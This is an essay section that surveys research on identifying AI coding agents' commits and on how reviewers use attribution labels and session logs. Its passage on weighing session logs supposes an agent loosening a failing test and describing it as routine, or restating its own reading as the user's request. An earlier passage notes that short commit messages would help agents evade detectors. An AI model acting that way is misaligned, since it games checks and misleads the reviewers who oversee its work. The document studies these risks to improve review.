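### Telling agents apart by their habits

Researchers could try to recognise unmarked agent work by its style. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to predict which of five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code) had submitted a pull request. The classifier was trained on 33,580 pull requests from AIDev and used 41 measurements, such as description length, number of commits and how often the code had comments.

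Ghaleb reports an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A random forest, a simpler method, scored 94.9%. But Codex had submitted 65% of the pull requests, so a program that always answered "Codex" would have been right that often. The 97.2% score weights each agent by its number of pull requests. If all five agents counted equally, it would be about 89%. For Claude Code, the rarest agent, precision was 82% and recall was 57%. The classifier misattributed 137 of Claude Code's 458 pull requests to Devin.

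All the pull requests came from these five agents, so the classifier was never tested on work by people or unfamiliar agents. The study therefore doesn't support Ghaleb's suggestion that maintainers could use the classifier to flag undisclosed AI work. Ghaleb also left the agents' marks in the text, which affected the measurements. The most useful measurement was how often commit messages ran to more than one line. A co-author trailer takes up a line of its own, so the classifier may partly have been detecting trailers.

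In a second study of the same pull requests, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) addressed these problems by removing trailers, links to the tools, their standard templates and their names before measuring anything. The share of Copilot's commit messages with more than one line fell from 55% to 2%. Codex's messages, which the first study had described as long and multi-line, were unusually short without the marks.

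AgenTag is a model that learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together, using their descriptions, commit messages, code and the 41 measurements. Its weighted F1 score was 0.957, against 0.954 for the method behind the first study's best result. With all agents weighted equally, the older method scored slightly higher, at 0.854 against 0.840. The wording mattered far more than the code, which added almost nothing.

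When AgenTag used only descriptions and commit messages, removing the marks lowered its overall score only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.947. For Claude Code, however, the score fell from 0.717 to 0.446, the lowest among the five agents. AgenTag is most needed for Claude Code, because that agent works under the developer's account and AIDev could identify its pull requests only by their trailers.

Ghaleb also tested AgenTag on 6,403 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. On samples with equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, it separated the two with an F1 of 0.89. The F1 was 0.81 when AgenTag used only descriptions and was trained and tested on separate repositories. The human labels were not entirely reliable either, since 334 of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human set (5.0%) openly mentioned an AI agent, for example in a trailer.

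Ghaleb trained AgenTag on four agents and tested whether it could flag the fifth as unknown. Its AUC averaged 0.837. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random item of the kind it is looking for above a random item of the other kind, and guessing gives 0.5. The same information without the learned grouping gave 0.756. But the test included no human work. A person's pull request might also look unlike those of the four known agents, and a maintainer would need to tell it apart from an unfamiliar agent's.

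### Looking for unmarked commits

Horikawa and colleagues set a harder and more realistic task. They took 7.8 million commits, labelled agents' commits by their marks, and then hid the marks from the detectors. Each detector had to separate agent commits from human ones in projects it had not seen. Marked agent commits made up 5.9% of the test set, close to the share the researchers had found in practice, whereas Ghaleb's agent-or-human test used equal numbers of each.

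The best detector counted words in the commit message and code. It had an AUC of 0.859, which sounds good, but its precision was 0.332 and its recall 0.497. For 10,000 commits, those rates would mean roughly this:

| Label from marks | Flagged as an agent's | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (590 commits) | 293 | 297 |
| Human (9,410 commits) | 590 | 8,820 |

The detector flags half of the agents' commits and about 6% of human commits. Humans write so many more commits that their flagged commits outnumber the agents' two to one.

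The detectors relied heavily on the fact that agents write more than people. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. A detector that used 32 measurements had an AUC of 0.792, while a simple baseline that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached 0.789. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same project and month, the 32-measurement detector's AUC fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing. Telling an agent to keep its messages short would probably make its commits much harder to detect.

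OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, was also tested as a detector. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, it had an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, compared with 0.783 for the 32-measurement detector. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

The results were worse for agents missing from the training data:

| Unfamiliar agent | AUC, 32 measurements | AUC, word counts | Recall, 32 measurements |
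|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 | 0.005 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 | 0.250 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 | 0.552 |

A recall of 0.005 means the detector found about 700 of Claude Code's 141,034 commits. The AUC shows that it tended to score Claude Code's commits above human ones, but few of them reached the cut-off that had worked best for the other agents. Of the commits it flagged, 6.9% were Claude Code's, hardly more than the 6.0% expected from a random choice. The results for Cursor look much better but come from only 1,160 commits.

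Even familiar agents can become harder to recognise. The AUC for Copilot of a detector trained only on commits from June 2025 fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. Horikawa and colleagues think changes in how projects merged Copilot's work may explain this, because fewer of its commits had the "Initial plan" line during the dip. A researcher using this detector to track Copilot could have reported a decline in its use that had not happened.

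These error rates depend on uncertain labels. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as human if it has no recognised mark and doesn't come from an ordinary bot. By that rule, most of the 1,990 unmarked commits in Lu and colleagues' repository would probably count as human, and a detector that correctly attributed one to an agent would be scored as wrong. The true precision could therefore be higher than 0.332, but we can't tell by how much without knowing who wrote the unmarked commits. Agents' unmarked commits may also differ from their marked ones in ways that hiding the marks can't reproduce.

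Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that the maintainer of an open-source media player closed as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and no commit in it named an agent. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. Given the size of the change, a detector might well have scored it as likely AI-generated, but that would not have shown that the contributor was lying.

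### From a tool's name to a session

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies Claude Code as the author of Ana's fix. Its output is one of five product names. If Ana ran Claude Code forty times in September, that name fits all forty sessions equally well, along with every other user's sessions. The classifier can recognise the product only by habits its sessions share, and those habits can't show which session wrote the fix. Horikawa and colleagues' detectors give even less information because they don't identify the agent.

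The product's name may not identify the model either. Lu and colleagues' project used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, and some of its agent software could run several of them. Even the project's usage records lacked a model name for about 2% of the tokens. No description of style would have supplied the missing names, or shown what a developer had asked for and which tests the agent had run.

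Tracing a commit to its session requires comparing it with saved transcripts. *Who Approved This?* searched about 2,240 session files from a startup for the command that had opened each pull request. A match identified the session, with its prompts and tool calls, even when neither the pull request nor its commits had any mark.

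## What reviewers do with attribution and session logs

*Who Approved This?* searched saved session files, but few reviewers have the time or access to do that. A reviewer with a queue of changes needs an agent's name or a link to its log to be useful at a glance. Either could help them decide how closely to read a change, understand why someone made it, or check a claim such as "All tests pass". Most research so far is about how closely people read.

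### How other developers respond to disclosure

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories, dated 2023 to 2025. Kraishan searched commit messages for the names of AI tools and for terms such as "LLM", then used software to sort the messages by their wording:

| What the message did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credited an AI with the code | "Generated by Copilot" | 29.5% |
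| Acknowledged help | "ChatGPT helped" | 1.0% |
| Only mentioned a tool | "Adding Copilot support" | 64.8% |
| Contained no AI term | | 4.8% |

The 29.5% is not the share of AI-written commits that disclose AI use. The search could match a handwritten commit that adds Copilot support to a program, and it would have missed commits by developers who used an AI without naming it.

Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it with the code. The figure was 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor. Default settings are a simpler explanation for this than Kraishan's suggestion that each tool's users have developed their own norms about openness. Claude Code labels its commits unless the user turns this off, whereas VS Code had no setting for crediting Copilot until March 2026. The share of messages crediting an AI also rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40%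 in late 2025, and Kraishan thinks growing use of Claude contributed to the rise.

Kraishan compared the responses to 311 pull requests that credited an AI and to 2,897 that only mentioned one. Those that credited an AI received more comments on average (3.68 against 3.05), and a larger share of their comments contained questions (38.4% against 31.2%). Both differences were small relative to the variation between pull requests. The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups.

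This is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure, because the two groups contain different kinds of work. A pull request that adds Copilot support to an editor may attract fewer questions than one containing a new AI-written feature, however each is labeled. Kraishan also describes the sample inconsistently, reporting that the study kept only repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) but that 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer.

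Kraishan's comment counts also leave out developers who see the AI label and leave without commenting. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, the blogger PeskyPotato (2026) describes using AI trailers to find projects to avoid. PeskyPotato takes heavy AI use in a project's history as a sign that the author may not care much about the project and that agents would soon overwrite any contribution.

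### Experiments with AI labels

An experimenter can show people the same code with and without an AI label, so the quality of the code can't explain any difference in their response.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. Each participant reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. Some files had a highlighted header that labelled part of the code as generated by a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and gave a date and a prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without the header.

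Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. But their eyes jumped about the same distance each time. People make shorter jumps when they read in more detail, so Khojah and colleagues interpret this as no change in thoroughness. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure how many each person found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. The label was also far more conspicuous than a trailer at the bottom of a commit message.

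*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested a less prominent label on 447 Microsoft engineers. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and the page gave the author's job title as either Level 1 or Principal, a much more senior grade.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. On a standardised scale, the label lowered ratings of the author's competence by an estimated 0.034. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. But engineers rated the author's competence 0.178 higher and the code 0.148 higher when they thought the author's job title was Principal.

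Butler and colleagues think their participants did not penalise AI use because they were used to it. Of these participants, 97.8% generated code with AI themselves. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues supports this explanation. Reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no such bias.

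Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label, in which case it couldn't have influenced them. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had seen it. Written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases where the label was present and in 7 of 236 where it wasn't, so some people did notice. Trailers are easy to overlook in real reviews too.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise three other experiments:

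- Huang and colleagues showed pull requests to 37 students and named a man, a woman or a machine as the author. The students accepted the machine's work slightly less often. The machine was an automated repair tool, since the study predates today's coding agents.
- Tang and colleagues watched 28 students check and repair AI-generated code. Those who knew where it came from put more effort into some kinds of checking.
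- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed change, and found no statistically supported effect of labelling it as human or AI work. More complex code did make people accept more incorrect changes.

Together, the experiments suggest that a label is more likely to affect how people look at code than whether they accept it. That could still help if people look in the right places, but Singh's result suggests that a warning about complicated code might do more good than one about AI.

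A label may also lose its effect in projects where nearly every change carries one, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. In a project like Lu and colleagues', where agents wrote everything, an accurate label on each commit would not help a reviewer choose which commits to read first. A record of which parts an agent wrote and which a person later changed would be more informative.

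### How closely reviewers say they read

Rahman and colleagues also ran their own survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They asked each person the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI:

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
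| Would block approval if part of the change could not be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who was responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Wants an explicit statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Wants a summary of which parts are AI-generated and which are manually edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |

The two studies asked different questions, which may be why these answers seem to conflict with the results at Microsoft. Butler and colleagues described a person who had used AI, so there was still a human author to hold responsible. Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that an AI had mostly written, and some respondents probably pictured the large, careless submissions they had seen before. The survey also put the human and AI versions of each question on the same page, always with the human one first, which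 may have encouraged people to answer them differently.

Respondents said they were willing to review AI-authored work if the change was limited in scope and a responsive person took responsibility for it, according to a companion paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement.

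What people do may differ from what they report. According to the same paper, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have read the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more correction.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-generated pull requests in the AIDev dataset received no review. Human-written pull requests in the same repositories were more likely to be reviewed by humans alone. When humans took part in reviewing an agent's work, they often gave the agent instructions instead of a separate assessment. A comment such as "@copilot, use the existing rounding function" doesn't show that the person who wrote it read the rest of the change. A team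 could therefore have a strict policy on AI code and plenty of human comments without anyone having examined the whole change.

### Finding out why someone made a change

GitHub links Copilot's commits to session logs for this purpose, but its guide gives no figures on how often people use the links. None of the studies described here measured how often reviewers open a session log, how long they spend on it, or whether it changes their decision.

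The closest evidence comes from Khojah and colleagues' experiment, in which 14 of the 32 participants used the prompts. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, while others read it as background. One prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the description inside the function referred to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who had read the prompt could tell which unit was intended.

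The experiment made this unusually easy. Participants saw a single sentence directly above the code, whereas a reviewer on GitHub has to follow a link and may find a conversation that lasted several hours. The prompts were also fictional, since no AI had written the code, and participants could not check them.

In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of a tool for tracking AI-assisted programming, participants disagreed about whether seeing the AI interaction history would affect their code reviews. They were more consistent about wanting to track the AI's edits in their own work, and one wanted to see which prompts had produced which code. This kind of record may therefore be most useful to the person who ran the session.

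In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 158 people described AI-authored pull requests as harder to approve, and 47 of them mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether the submitter understood the code. Yet for complicated logic, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author to clarify, while only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. That person may know what they wanted but not why the agent chose a particular solution.

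A session log could fill some of that gap, but Rahman and colleagues list neither session logs nor prompts among their options for useful supporting material. The 35.6% who wanted a summary of AI-generated and manually edited parts were asking for something much shorter than a log, and Git AI's line records come closer to providing it.

### Checking a claim that the tests passed

Researchers have used session logs to check agents' claims, as in *AgentSWE*, but no comparable evidence shows that reviewers do this in their daily work. Khojah and colleagues deliberately provided no tests, and Butler and colleagues asked only for reviews of short pieces of code.

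When reviewers doubt a claim, most say they would repeat the check. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65.0% would run or inspect the tests to verify complicated logic in an AI-authored pull request, compared with 52.1% for a human-authored one. Some would rewrite part of the logic themselves: 20.5% for an AI-authored pull request and 11.1% for a human-authored one. Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they took, with 1 taking the most time. Running the code locally had an average rank of 4.91 for AI-authored work and 5.98 for human-authored work.

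At the same time, fewer people would approve an AI-authored change mainly because tests covered its risky parts (23.8%, down from 41.0%). More than half (55.2%) would want to reason through the critical cases themselves. Passing tests can hide an agent's misunderstanding. If an agent misunderstands a tax rule, it may write the same mistake into both the code and the test. The test will then pass, and a complete log will show only that it passed.

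Some respondents rejected the agent's account altogether. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This distrust is sensible for statements in a pull request description, which the model writes, but a reviewer who extends it to test output recorded by the program around the model will discard good evidence.

### Agents that review agents' work

AI reviewers may be well suited to reading long session logs because software can read them much faster than a person can. AI reviewers are already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. AI products had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

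The same product usually wrote and reviewed the change. This happened in 208,145 pull requests, while a different product reviewed 45,269, and some received both kinds of review. Among pull requests with an AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, while Claude Code reviewed only 0.5% of its own. The most common pairing of different products was Codex as the author and Copilot as the reviewer.

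The totals are lower bounds, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could count only agents that left a recognisable mark. They looked only at AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed the same pull requests.

The study's data doesn't show whether the reviewing agents received the session log or only the diff, because public records include a reviewer's comments but not its input. When Copilot reviews its own work, GitHub runs the reviewer and stores the log, so it could give the reviewer the log. When Copilot reviews a change by Codex, the session took place in OpenAI's product, so someone would have to pass the log to GitHub. Most reviews of one product's work by another therefore probably rely on the code and the pull request page, though the study can't confirm this.

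Where the records were complete, the first review arrived after a median of 1.2 minutes when it came from a different product than the one that wrote the pull request, and 4.7 minutes when it came from the same product. An AI model could read a fairly long log in that time, so the speed of the reviews doesn't show whether reviewers read the logs. The gap also doesn't show that products take more care over their own work, because Copilot is a slow reviewer and accounts for most of the same-product reviews.

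An AI reviewer's comments vary with which agent wrote the pull request. CodeRabbit, a dedicated review tool, marked 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring the code, but only 10.5% of those on Copilot's. The two agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so this doesn't show that either wrote better code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not check whether any of the comments were correct.

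They also warn that an author and a reviewer built on related models may share the same blind spots. A log wouldn't necessarily help, because if the author explains a mistaken assumption in it, a reviewer with similar training may find the explanation convincing. The log would be more useful for factual checks, such as whether the last test run came after the last edit, which a simple program could do without a language model.

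### The case for and against reading logs

The best reason to open a session log is probably to read the prompt. Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix rounding on invoices, and the agent also changes how the program rounds salaries. The pull request describes both changes as a single fix. A reviewer can see both in the diff, but needs the prompt to learn that Ana asked for only one.

Ana could avoid this by putting her request in the pull request description, which would be quicker to read than a log. Gilbert proposed much the same for kernel patches. The description works well if she copies the prompt accurately and includes any later instructions. But when the agent writes it, the agent may present its own interpretation as the original request, and the reviewer needs the log to tell the difference.

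A log can also show that an agent skipped checks, such as by not repeating tests after its final edit. Reviewers can rerun ordinary tests, but some checks are hard to repeat. If an agent claims that a change made a program 20% faster on a particular server, a reviewer without access to that server may have only the log as evidence.

The session log can include the agent's abandoned attempts. Ana's agent might first have corrected the shared rounding function, found that this broke the salary calculations, and added a special case for invoices instead. A reviewer who saw only the special case might ask for the change that had already failed. The log could also show that the agent had loosened a test because its new code kept failing it. The diff would include the looser test, but the agent's description might present it as a routine update.

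Most abandoned attempts are less interesting than this. Agents mistype commands, open the wrong files and try things that have no effect on the result. If a maintainer handles 20 agent pull requests a week, spending 15 minutes on each log adds five hours of work. Of the 158 people in Rahman and colleagues' survey who found AI-authored work harder to approve, 42 already complained about its size or volume.

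Reviewers can save time by reading logs selectively. For a small change, it may be enough to read the prompts, find the last test command and check what the agent edited afterwards. For routine work, Rahman and colleagues suggest a short summary of the change's origin and tests, with more evidence for changes that affect security or move important data. It is worth reading the full log when the change is risky or the code doesn't match its description. If every reviewer had to read every log, they would probably skim them, or approve changes without reading either the log or the code.

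The more serious objection is that a log could make reviews worse. An agent's reasoning is often fluent and confident, and a reviewer who has followed it may feel that they have checked the code when they have only read an argument for it. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. A persuasive log might also draw attention away from the code.

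As a precaution, reviewers can read the code and form an opinion before opening the log. They can then start with the commands and their output, and read the agent's reasoning only if something is still unclear. This should help, but there is no direct evidence that it does, because none of the experiments gave reviewers a full session log. A useful test would give two groups the same faulty change, let only one group read the log, and measure how many faults each group found and how long they took.
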